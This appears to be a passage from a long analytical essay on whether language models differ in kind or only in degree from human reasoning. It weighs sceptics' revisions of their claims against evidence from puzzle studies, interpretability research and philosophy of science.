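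Some sceptics retreat to the claim that the training data must have contained something similar. That is hard to refute, because almost everything resembles something somebody has written. A person who solves a new equation by a textbook method has also seen something similar. The claim is worth testing only if the sceptic says beforehand how similar a training example has to be to count.

### "It is no longer the kind of system I meant"

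Gary Marcus has argued for decades that AI needs to combine neural networks with symbolic methods, meaning explicit rules, databases and ordinary computer code. He calls the combination neurosymbolic AI. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he applied the term to Claude Code, an Anthropic program that writes software. He pointed to a 3,167-line section of its leaked source code that is full of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He concluded that Claude Code is not a pure language model, and that its success is a "massive vindication" of his view.

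Marcus (2025) had made a similar argument nine months earlier about two reasoning systems, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*. He noted that Grok 4 did much better on a very hard exam when it could use software tools. He also cited research on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between pegs. When researchers at Apple made models solve it without writing code, the models broke down at eight rings, which takes at least 255 moves. Models did much better when another group let them write a program for the puzzle.

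A sceptic who made a claim about one kind of system is entitled to point out that a different kind has succeeded. Some systems are clearly hybrids. Scientific American gives the example of Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, which solves olympiad geometry problems. A language model suggests lines and points to add to a diagram, and a program with explicit rules of geometry does the deduction. AlphaGeometry would not refute the claim that language models can't do geometrical proofs.

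The case of Claude Code is less clear. Every program that runs a language model contains ordinary code, and as one reader pointed out in reply to Marcus, OpenAI used simple text matching to catch harmful output from GPT-3. The answer depends on which part of the system supplies the ability that the sceptic said was missing. The language model has to work out what to calculate and write the program before a tool can run it. But programs for the Tower of Hanoi are in many textbooks, so a model could have memorised one.

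Engineers can test this by putting an older language model inside the new version of Claude Code, and the new model inside a much simpler program. If the old model still fails and the new one still succeeds, most of the improvement came from the language model. If the old model succeeds and the new one fails, Marcus has a strong case.

The 2025 olympiad results come close to such a test, because the systems had no tools. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes an OpenAI researcher who says that the company's model worked under the same rules as the human contestants, with no internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. According to a second post by Willison (2025), neither OpenAI's system nor Google's used Lean, a program that checks formal proofs. This is evidence that a language model can do such mathematics without using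 symbolic tools while solving the problems. But as Marcus complained at the time, the companies published almost nothing about how they designed or trained the systems, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' own accounts.

Reinforcement learning makes the boundary harder to draw. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a LessWrong post, gives the usual reply that reasoning models are still fundamentally language models, "just with a bunch of extra reinforcement learning". But these models no longer learn only by predicting text. If they succeed at a task, that refutes the claim that a transformer can't do it, but not the claim that it can't be learned from text alone.

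Marcus defines a pure language model very narrowly. In the 2025 essay he calls GPT-2 one but suspects that GPT-4 was not, because it probably had some symbolic filters among its safeguards. A filter that blocks offensive replies doesn't help a model to reason, and if having one is enough to disqualify a system, nearly every commercial product falls outside his claim. He also comes close to crediting the successes of mixed systems to their symbolic parts and blaming their failures on the neural network. No result could count against someone who did this consistently. It would be fairer to classify a system before seeing how it performs.

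To his credit, Marcus did some of this in 2022. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he gave a 90% probability that general intelligence will require a paradigm shift and an 80% probability that it will require symbols. Alexander's figures were 60% and 34%. Marcus said he would count it as a shift if developers made language models just one component of a larger system, with a memory for symbolic statements that the system could read and write. Claude Code arguably meets part of that description, since it can store notes and code in files. Marcus also foresaw the present argument, writing that both sides might claim victory if the first general AI turned out to be half language model and half symbolic system.

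Marcus also said what would prove him wrong. He would post a video admitting his mistake if "GPT-10" were just a bigger GPT-3 with no additions and could follow whole novels and films, answer subtle questions about the characters and tell us when to laugh. This is a real commitment, but developers have since added so much to their models that nobody is likely to build the system he described. His claim about pure scaling may be correct and never be tested. In that case, we could infer very little from it about the systems that companies are building.

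Alexander took up this last point in May 2026. His essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* is about people who say that language models can't become generally intelligent, and who conclude that such intelligence must be far off. He grants the premise for the sake of argument and rejects the conclusion, because the necessary change might be no bigger than earlier ones and might come soon. Transformers appeared nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning sixteen. He then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb which says that something will probably last about as long again as it has already lasted. A simple version of the rule gives the chance that no comparable advance arrives in the next t years, when the last one came T years ago:

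P(no advance within t years) = T / (T + t)

The chance that the advance has not yet come is 50% when t equals T, so the median wait for something as important as the transformer is nine years. The chance is 75% when t is a third of T, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within three years. For something as important as deep learning, there is a 25% chance that it comes within a little over five years.

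The rule is very rough, and Alexander's answer depends on which past advances he treats as comparable. The rule also estimates when some equally important advance will come, which may not be the one that general intelligence requires. Still, the essay makes a good case that a limit on pure language models, even a real one, is a poor reason to expect a long delay. A sceptic who attributes a success to a new kind of system has conceded that the old limit did not stop AI developers for long.

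### "It works on average, but you can't rely on it"

By 2022, newer versions of GPT-3 could correctly answer several of the questions that Marcus and Ernest Davis had used to expose errors in the original. Marcus saw "zero qualitative change" in this. He said the wording of particular questions did not matter because the general problem was that the models were still easy to break. To demonstrate this, Davis tried the instruction "Let's think step by step", which had recently raised GPT-3's scores on some benchmarks. On his first attempt, he asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and GPT-3 produced a step-by-step answer that it would take nine months.

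Davis also found a flaw in Alexander's evidence for improvement. Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that only the new version got wrong. Suppose that two versions each answer any question correctly 60% of the time, at random. The second will correctly answer about 60% of the questions that the first got wrong. That looks like an improvement from 0% to 60%, though the two versions are equally good. When Davis reran the full set of questions from their 2020 article, he found a much smaller improvement, with some new mistakes.

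But Marcus and Davis had also selected their questions. They had tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, dropped the ones it answered sensibly and kept no record of those. They disclosed this and said their questions were not a representative sample. So the questions could show that GPT-3 makes certain kinds of mistakes, but not how often, and any later version was bound to look better on them.

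Alexander replied that people make such mistakes too, including adults. He cited interviews that the psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in Uzbekistan. Luria told one man that all bears are white where there is always snow and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya, then asked what colour the bears are there. The man answered that he had seen only black bears and did not talk about what he had not seen. He obviously had a model of the world, but he did not answer as a logician would.

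Unreliability is often an excellent reason not to trust a system with important work, but it is weaker evidence about what kind of cognition the system has. For that, the pattern of mistakes matters more than the average score. Two models might each answer 90% of questions correctly. The first makes occasional slips on every kind of question, and usually succeeds on a second attempt. The second is perfect on most kinds but always fails when it has to work out what causes what. Only the second seems to be missing an ability. Researchers could tell them apart by drawing new questions at random from a large pool, asking each question several times and in different words, and giving the same questions to people.

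Marcus insisted that he had not moved the goalposts, because his goals were already in *Rebooting AI*, the 2019 book that he and Davis finished before they had heard of GPT-2. The weaknesses he finds in AI have stayed much the same, and include reasoning about physical objects, time and causes. But he had not said how few mistakes a system could make and still meet his goals. In 2022 he allowed that it might take three paragraphs instead of one to make GPT-4 fail, but he did not treat this as progress on the underlying problem. If it takes more and more effort to make a model fail, at some point its remaining failures will be no worse than those of a careful person. A sceptic who wants the charge of unreliability to be testable should say roughly where that point is.

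### "The question was about the human mind"

In a 2022 debate about GPT-3 on Scott Aaronson's blog, the psychologist Steven Pinker separated the scientific question of whether people think and speak as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether enlarging such models is the way to build better AI. He thought Marcus and Davis were investigating the scientific question, so he regarded new tests after each success as normal science, since researchers need more precise tests as they learn more.

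Pinker also had evidence that did not depend on GPT-3's mistakes. GPT-3 had trained on about half a trillion words, which he equated with 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children speak quite well after three years. Children also need other people around them. Hearing children of deaf parents do not learn to speak from radio and television, but GPT-3 learned from text alone. These facts would still hold if a model passed every test in this report, so Pinker's claim that people learn language differently has a solid basis.

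Aaronson was more interested in what the machines would be able to do. Marcus reports that Aaronson told him the most useful thing a critic could offer was a task that GPT-3 did badly and that GPT-10 would still do badly without new ideas. Facts about how children learn don't supply such a task, because a machine that needed 10,000 years of speech to learn what a child learns in three years might still do the child's homework perfectly.

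We can check this reply against what the person claimed before the success. Someone who made claims only about people can fairly say that a machine's achievement doesn't refute those claims. Pinker also made claims about machines. He doubted that each new GPT would avoid the mistakes of the one before, and he wrote that nobody was using GPT-3 to answer email or to write articles or legal briefs, except to show how well it could fake them. He offered this as a sign that such a program lacks something essential to language, since it had no way to represent intentions. People now use language models for all of these purposes, and he can't defend that part of his letter by saying that he was talking about the mind. He did admit that the new networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do.

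The blogger nostalgebraist, who also wrote the 2021 post by "nost" about larger language models, had made almost the opposite complaint in 2019. According to nostalgebraist, Marcus and Pinker had spent years studying how a mind or a network could produce grammatical language, but when a network did so, they only wanted to discuss whether it was the right path to AI. GPT-2 wrote long, well-formed sentences in many styles. After further training on Vladimir Nabokov's novels, it produced passages that nostalgebraist thought would have been good even for Nabokov.

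This was especially awkward for Marcus, because his 2001 book had urged researchers to ask which features of a network's design let it capture the facts of language. GPT-2 was a new network to study this way, but in 2019 he instead complained that deep learning had no direct way to compose meanings. The blogger replied that either GPT-2 composes them indirectly, or fluent writing doesn't require composing them, which would be a remarkable discovery. Either way, GPT-2 was important evidence for the science of language.

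The argument doesn't show which half of the dilemma is true. GPT-2 had mixed results on a version of the wug test, in which children supply the plural of an invented word such as "wug". It might have learned to write well without learning some of the rules that children learn first. But a sceptic who accepts that explanation should no longer treat fluent writing as a sign of strong cognition.

About a year later, nostalgebraist withdrew part of the charge. GPT-2 still seemed to be valuable evidence that scholars were neglecting, but two other claims had not held up:

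- The 2019 post had suggested that the transformer's design was specially suited to language. Research at OpenAI in 2020 made it more plausible that an older type of network would do about as well with enough data and computation, and showed that transformers also improve with scale on images, video and mathematics.
- It had exaggerated how closely transformers resemble what Marcus wanted in 2001. He had hoped that researchers would deliberately build human knowledge into networks. Transformers have more structure than the simplest networks, but nobody designed that structure to enforce the rules of language.

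The second correction helps Marcus because it means that the success of transformers was not a success for his own programme, so he was not simply refusing to recognise one. But nostalgebraist had also come to think that Marcus would go on believing systems like GPT-2 were a mistake whatever they did. Marcus promised in 2022 to admit error over GPT-10, which counts against this, although the conditions he attached make the promise easy to keep.

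### How believers explain failures away

Believers in machine intelligence deal with a model's failures in similar ways. They may say that someone asked the question badly, that the next model will get it right, or that the test contained a mistake.

Bad prompting sometimes does explain a model's failure. "Let's think step by step" improved GPT-3's scores on some problems without any change to its weights, so the earlier scores had understated what it could do. But people who keep rewording a question until the answer is right are using their own knowledge of the answer. If a model guesses at random on a yes-or-no question, and its guesses are independent, five prompts have a 97% chance of producing at least one right answer. To rule this out, the believer should choose a prompt using one set of questions and test it, unchanged, on another.

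The claim that the next model will fix a problem has often been right, and Alexander relied on it in his bet about image generators. His post *My Bet* records that his opponent, Vitor, thought a true solution might be "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence. Alexander could have lost because he agreed to specific prompts and a deadline. Without a deadline, he could have answered every failure by saying that a later model would succeed.

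Alexander offers a more ambitious version in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He predicts that if language models stop improving with scale, companies will spend a few months trying new ideas until one works, and progress will then continue from where it stopped. Like Marcus on hybrid systems, Alexander appeals to a new kind of system, but he expects it to overcome failures, whereas Marcus uses it to explain successes. Alexander's prediction is easier to test because "a few months" is a short time. It would be wrong if progress stalled for several years while companies kept spending heavily.

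Faulty tests are also common, as the audits of the two programming benchmarks showed. More than half of the difficult problems that OpenAI reviewed in SWE-bench Verified were unfair to the models. But a believer who checks only a model's failures will find only reasons to raise its score, so judging how good the model is requires checking its successes just as closely. The review of SWE-bench Pro also looked for tests that were too lenient. Human engineers flagged 9.4% of the problems for this fault, and the automated review flagged 4.1%.

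## What evidence other than task success bears on the divide?

Nobody wrote down a language model's method, as engineers did for Deep Blue, so researchers have to work it out. They can alter a task and see whether the model still succeeds, examine the activity inside the network, or study which things the model learns easily. These studies can provide evidence about the divide even when test scores can't.

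### A machine that looks up its replies

A test score can't settle the matter alone, because very different processes can produce the same behaviour. The philosopher Ned Block made this point in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with an imaginary machine. People could type only finitely many conversations in an hour, so in principle a large and clever team could list all the ones in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time someone types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that starts with everything typed so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha for an hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

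Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones uses each grandmaster's moves against the other. Once we know this, we stop treating his play as evidence that he is good at chess.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this. Block doesn't think that an intelligent system has to work as people do. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they talked and traded with us but processed information quite differently. His argument excludes at least one kind of process and leaves many others open.

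No real language model could be Block's machine. If a person had only 1,000 possible sentences to choose from at each of 30 turns, the machine's list would need about 10⁹⁰ branches, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No model could store more than a tiny fraction of them. A model that replies sensibly to new remarks must therefore use some more general method, but it may also have memorised many answers, so the practical question is how general its methods are.

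### Competence and performance

A failure can mislead us too, as when a nervous student fails an exam on a subject she knows well. In 1965 Chomsky distinguished competence, what a system can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes the psychologist Chaz Firestone's 2020 argument that comparisons between people and machines should respect this distinction.

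The same book gives the example of false-belief tests, which check whether someone can keep track of another person's mistaken belief. A model without post-training may be unable to answer in the format the test requires. But it may still give the correct continuation of the story a higher probability than the wrong one, which suggests that it can track the mistaken belief and that the format hid this ability.

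In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks an ability whenever it fails a test of that ability, even though something else may have interfered. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses another unfair practice, which is comparing machines with an inflated idea of what people can do. For example, a linguist might excuse a person's grammatical slips as mere performance, yet demand a nearly perfect score before granting that a model has learned the grammar. Researchers can avoid this by giving people and models the same test under matched conditions and counting both sides' mistakes.

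A believer could easily use the distinction to excuse every failure as one of performance. The claim is testable only if the believer names the factor that interfered and predicts that the model will succeed without it. Critics of a well-known study by Apple researchers did roughly this in 2025.

### Altered problems and longer puzzles

A simple way to look for memorised answers is to change details that shouldn't matter. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple rewrote school arithmetic problems with new names and numbers, and the models of the time scored somewhat lower on the new versions. Scores fell much further when the researchers added an irrelevant remark. In one problem about counting the kiwis someone picked over three days, the remark was that five of them were a bit smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five from the total.

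These results suggest that the models relied partly on the usual form of school problems, in which every number is normally meant to be used. But people also fall for trick questions, and the models still solved many of the altered problems. The results therefore support a difference of degree, in which the models' methods are less general than a careful person's.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) made puzzles longer without changing their rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving a stack of n disks to another peg takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In a second puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging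 stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and used a program to check every move.

They compared reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same models and found three stages:

- On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less.
- On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better.
- On the hardest puzzles, both failed completely.

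As the puzzles approached the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room to write more. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. The researchers suggested that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, blamed the tests. His first main objection was that some of the river puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot all get across in a boat that holds three, yet the models received zero for not solving those puzzles. He also objected that the models were cutting long answers short. One wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks,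 they nearly always got it right, though he admits that he ran too few trials for firm conclusions.

The objection about the river puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed the impossible cases from a revised version. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed on puzzles with three or more pairs, and that the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. The objection about length is much weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, a move takes about 10 tokens, so the 255 moves for eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. The models also tended to make their first illegal or wrong move after about 40 moves, whereas simply cutting the output short to save space would have produced a correct list that ended early.

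Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was nearly perfect with five disks and close to zero with eight. Random slips at a steady rate, like those a person would make when copying out hundreds of moves, don't explain this drop. Suppose a model solves the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, 95% of the time. If every move carried the same independent risk of error, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66% of the time. Claude's risk of error per move must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew.

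Researchers later tried to remove other possible causes of models' failure at the Tower of Hanoi. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) divided the task into steps and had models work through it in dialogue, but the models still had trouble at around eight disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) let models make one move at a time and see the resulting position, but their performance still collapsed. The failure therefore seems to be real.

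It is less clear what this means. A model that writes a correct program but can't carry out the same procedure step by step seems to have learned the method but to execute it unreliably. But as Shojaee and colleagues note, the program was probably in the training data. The most awkward result for believers in machine thinking is the comparison between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in a river-crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger river puzzles are rare on the web. If so, a puzzle's familiarity mattered more than its length. Lawsen argues that length is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is nearly automatic, while rearranging blocks is much harder. The river puzzle also offers more choices at each move, which probably explains part of the gap, but finding an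 11-move solution doesn't require a large search.

If the difference were one of kind, the collapse should stay at about the same puzzle size however much developers improve the models. In the study, the reasoning models lasted longer than the ordinary ones before they failed, which is some evidence against this and better fits a difference of degree. All the models in this exchange date from 2025 or earlier, so the eight-disk figure doesn't establish a limit on the systems of late 2026. Repeating the test with current models would be informative, especially on rules that no one has published.

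### Board positions, sums and orbits

Researchers can also look for the process directly. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained a second network, called a probe, to identify which pieces were on which squares from the transformer's internal activity, and the probe was usually right.

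A probe can pick up information that a model contains but never uses, so the researchers also edited the transformer's internal activity to represent a different position. The transformer then mostly predicted moves that were legal in the edited position. This counts against the claim that a network trained only to continue sequences can never form a model of what produces them. But Othello is a very simple world with exact rules, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well a model trained on ordinary text represents the real one.

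In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of pathways estimated the sum, while another computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1.

This finding supports neither a difference in kind nor a difference of degree. The model's method differs from the textbook one, but as with Block's Martians, that doesn't make it unintelligent. The model also isn't retrieving a stored answer to "36 + 59". The finding does mean that a model's explanation of how it works is poor evidence of how it actually works. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, compare this with experiments in which people confidently give reasons for their behaviour that can't be the real ones.

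Better evidence for sceptics comes from astronomy. Kepler described the shapes of the planets' orbits, and Newton later explained them with a law of gravitational force. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would learn anything like Newton's law. Their test relies on how a learner generalises from a small amount of new information, which reveals what it already assumes. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics should need only a little extra training to predict the forces on planets correctly.

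The transformer predicted orbits very accurately. But when the researchers trained it further to predict forces, the formula that best fitted its answers made no physical sense. The transformer was about the size of GPT-2 and had trained on as many as 20 billion tokens, according to *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), so a shortage of data probably doesn't fully explain the failure. The failure matters in practice because models that did better on this kind of test were easier to adapt to new tasks that depended on the same underlying rules.

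Here, excellent prediction clearly did not bring an understanding of the cause, but this doesn't show that such a system can never move from prediction to understanding. *From Kepler to Newton* reports that a transformer did form representations of Newtonian forces after a few general changes, most importantly limiting its attention to the immediate past. None of these changes supplied the law of gravity. The obstacle was apparently how the researchers had set up the learning, so the two studies together count against a difference in kind. They also count against the idea that better prediction will always produce understanding by itself, as does the fact that people predicted the positions of planets for many centuries before anyone thought of Newton's law.

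### A workspace inside Claude

The most detailed study so far, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, July 2026), looked inside Anthropic's own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It started from a theory that most processing in the brain is automatic and specialised, but a small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many other processes can use it. We can talk about what is in the workspace, hold it in mind and reason with it.

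For each token in the model's vocabulary, the researchers calculated which pattern of internal activity makes the model more likely to produce that token, either immediately or later. They averaged the effect over 1,000 texts to pick out concepts that the model is generally ready to put into words, not just ones that happen to affect the next word in a single text. These patterns account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity at any layer.

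The researchers then tested whether the model reasons with these patterns. To complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model first has to identify the animal. The pattern for "spider" appeared in the model's middle layers, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swapping patterns produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

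The pattern for "spider" might have contained some of the pattern for "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the animals worked in earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model identified the animal before it had the answer.

Another experiment bears on Marcus's old question about rules with variables. When researchers replaced the model's pattern for "France" with the one for "China" in sentences about the country's capital, language and continent, all three answers changed correctly. We would expect this if the model had a general operation, such as "the capital of X", that it could apply to any country. In a wider set of 192 trials, though, such replacements succeeded only 76 times, or 101 times when the researchers doubled their strength. They worked best for countries and badly for number words.

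The model can do some things without the workspace. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked which language the passage was in, Claude answered French, and it gave "Bonjour" as the word for "hello". But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers also suppressed the ten most active patterns at every position. At full strength, this reduced the model's accuracy on two-step questions from almost perfect to almost zero, but hardly affected its ability to judge the sentiment of a text or find an answer in a passage. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the written steps replaced part of what the workspace does.

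These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that Claude only matches patterns, at least if that means it never works out an intermediate conclusion and uses it for something else. They do suggest a real distinction between automatic and flexible processing, which resembles the divide in some ways, but the same network does both. According to Dehaene and Naccache, the workspace already exists before post-training, when the model has learned only to predict text. So if this kind of flexible reasoning counts as strong cognition, training on prediction has produced some of it, which the divide claim says is impossible.

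A sceptic could reply that strong cognition requires more than this. Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the brain inspired the study, find many close parallels between Claude and the brain but also important differences. The brain keeps its workspace active through loops, whereas signals in a transformer travel in one direction during each pass. Both researchers think that writing one token after another may partly make up for this. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of events.

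The method can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it shows which concepts are active but not how they are connected. We can't tell from a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" whether the model represents the spider as having the legs. Gurnee and colleagues also can't yet predict which new tasks will need the workspace. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own systems, although *J-Space*, an article by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an openly available model. The study is good evidence against an absolute divide, but it doesn't show how far the flexible kind of processing extends.

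### Languages that people could not learn

Chomsky's claim that language models learn impossible languages as easily as real ones is about how they learn, not what they can do afterwards. Kallini and colleagues tested it by training small GPT-2 models on ordinary English and on altered versions of it. In one version, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural comes four words after the verb, a rule unlike any in a known human language. The models learned ordinary English more easily.

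Kallini and colleagues list two limitations of their experiment. They used only the GPT-2 design, and they made all their impossible languages out of English. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) repeated the test with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads words one at a time. The LSTM's results contrasted with GPT-2's, as earlier studies of such networks had suggested they would. Chomsky's claim may therefore be true of some types of network but not of all systems that learn from text.

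Some critics think the original experiment missed his point. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that the hardest languages in the test were hard because their words were in random order. Learning one was like learning many languages at once, which any learner would find hard. The models learned several other impossible languages easily. If children couldn't learn those, the models would be a poor guide to how children learn.

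The linguist Tim Hunter raised a different problem in 2025. Chomsky contrasts rules that count words with rules that depend on how words group into phrases. In the experiment's comparison language, the marker came directly after the verb, and a learner can place it there without knowing anything about phrases. The models may have been biased toward short distances rather than toward rules based on phrases.

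On balance, these studies support a difference of degree between networks and children. Some networks favour the patterns of real languages, but apparently less strongly than Chomsky thinks children do. Nobody can measure children's preference directly, because raising a child on an impossible language would be unethical. Linguists also have to infer which languages are impossible mostly from the ones that exist.

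Even if Chomsky were clearly shown to be right, we would learn little about whether language models can reason. A system that learned counting rules as easily as grammatical ones would differ from a child in how it acquires language, but it might still be good at mathematics. Adults can also follow a word-counting rule once someone explains it, and they do so by reasoning.

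## How can a fair revision be told from an excuse?

Someone who revises a claim after a machine does what they said was impossible may be correcting a mistake or protecting a belief. Guessing at their motives rarely settles which, and an honest person can still make a bad revision. Philosophers of science have instead asked what the revision predicts and what the theory had achieved before it needed revising.

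### Popper, Lakatos, Meehl and Mayo

Karl Popper thought that a scientific theory has to rule something out. He admired the risk in Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight, which astronomers tested during an eclipse in 1919. The philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog post *Heads I win, tails you lose?* quotes him as saying that if the effect is definitely absent, "then the theory is simply refuted". He contrasted this with psychological theories whose supporters could count practically any human behaviour as confirmation.

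An ad hoc revision reconciles a theory with a failed prediction without adding any new way for the theory to fail, so the theory rules out less. Vera, the invented critic, would be revising ad hoc if she said only that cryptic crosswords never required understanding. She could avoid this by adding that models rely on setters' usual conventions and will therefore fail whenever a setter invents a new kind of clue. Popper did not object to revisions that make a theory easier to test.

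Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes over time. A programme has core ideas that its supporters keep and surrounding assumptions that they are willing to change. It is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true, and degenerating if the changes only account for failed predictions. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay from May 2026, illustrates the difference with two examples from astronomy. When Uranus did not move as Newton's theory predicted, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where it should be. Johann Galle looked there and found Neptune. By contrast, astronomers who believed that the planets circle the Earth added epicycles, small circles on top of larger ones, to match each new observation, but predicted nothing new. Historians dispute how often they really did this, though the contrast is still useful.

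A fair revision can also be false. Urbain Le Verrier, who had calculated Neptune's position, later proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for Vulcan but never found it, and Einstein's general theory of relativity eventually explained the orbit. Proposing Vulcan was as reasonable as proposing Neptune, because astronomers could check either proposal with a telescope.

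The psychologist Paul Meehl argues in *Appraising and Amending Theories* (1990) that a theory deserves this much effort to save it only if it already has "money in the bank". He means an impressive record of predicting things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if the theory were false. Newton's theory had a strong record of this kind by 1846. For example, astronomers had used it to predict the return of Halley's comet, which reappeared roughly when they expected.

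In a passage quoted in *The Meehlian Corroboration-Verisimilitude Theory of Science*, Meehl denies that a theory's past successes can justify ad hoc revisions. He recognises three kinds, which Lakatos had distinguished: revisions that predict nothing new, revisions whose new predictions have not come true, and revisions that have no connection with the research programme's leading ideas.

The claim that weak and strong cognition differ in kind has little predictive success to support it so far. Sceptics correctly predicted that language models would go on making things up, but many people who reject a divide expected this too, so the result would not be surprising even if the claim were false.

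For Mayo, a claim passes a severe test only if the test would probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false. A prediction can therefore be made in advance and come true, yet give almost no support to the view behind it. By his own grading in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus got 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 right. He carried over from that year the prediction that artificial general intelligence would not arrive. Most people who believe in machine thinking didn't expect it in 2025 either, so this success is little evidence of who is right.

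These ideas suggest five questions for anyone who revises a claim about what machines can do:

1. Did they name the test before a machine passed it?
2. Does the revised view predict anything new?
3. Does it rest on a positive account of strong cognition?
4. Would people pass the same standard?
5. What result would make them give up the view?

### Predicting and explaining afterwards

*The paradox of predictivism* asks the reader to imagine choosing between two financial advisers. Both can explain why investments rose and fell over the past five years, but one gave his explanation before the five years began. Most of us would hire him. This is puzzling, because both explanations may fit the prices equally well. One explanation for our preference is that someone who speaks afterwards can try out many accounts and keep whichever fits, which someone who speaks first cannot do. A sceptic who explains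 a machine's success after the event is in the same position as the adviser who spoke afterwards.

Still, people sometimes make an honest discovery, late on, about what they meant by a word. *Summits and Goalposts* describes a seminar about friendships with chatbots. One student, who had made close friends entirely by text, had always assumed that they would meet if one of them travelled near the other. The student didn't notice this assumption until chatbots, which can't meet anyone, made it visible. The essay compares AI in such cases to the contrast dye that doctors use to show what an ordinary scan would miss.

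A late discovery like this should lead to predictions that someone can check, and it matters how risky those predictions are. In *A Bear Case*, which argues that current methods won't lead to general intelligence, Ruthenis (2025) recalls what he expected before he read about METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. He thought that the test problems might be in the training data, be too simple, come with strong hints, or take place in an unrealistically tidy setting. He then found that the last of these was true. He had predicted this, but he had listed so many possible flaws that almost any benchmark would have had one. He would have taken a real risk if he had named only the tidy setting and said how much worse the models would do in a messy one.

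### A positive account

A positive account says what strong cognition is, clearly enough that another person could design a test for it. It's easy to say only that a machine's success "isn't real reasoning". *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (Pfister and Jud, 2025) describes how critics denied that successes at chess, Go and translation showed intelligence.

Pfister and Jud think these critics had a point but were confusing intelligence as a collection of skills with intelligence as the ability to create new skills for unfamiliar conditions. If we use the second meaning, we can explain why a chess program isn't intelligent, without inventing a special excuse for chess. We can also say that an intelligent program would have to do well at tasks for which nobody had prepared it.

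A definition helps only if people keep to it. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, compared ways of defining artificial general intelligence, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim that it had already arrived, because AI outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks, held up only under definitions based on performance, not under those based on learning new skills. A sceptic could avoid ever admitting a mistake by switching to a stricter definition after every success, and a believer could do the same by switching to a looser one after every disappointment.

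### Would people pass?

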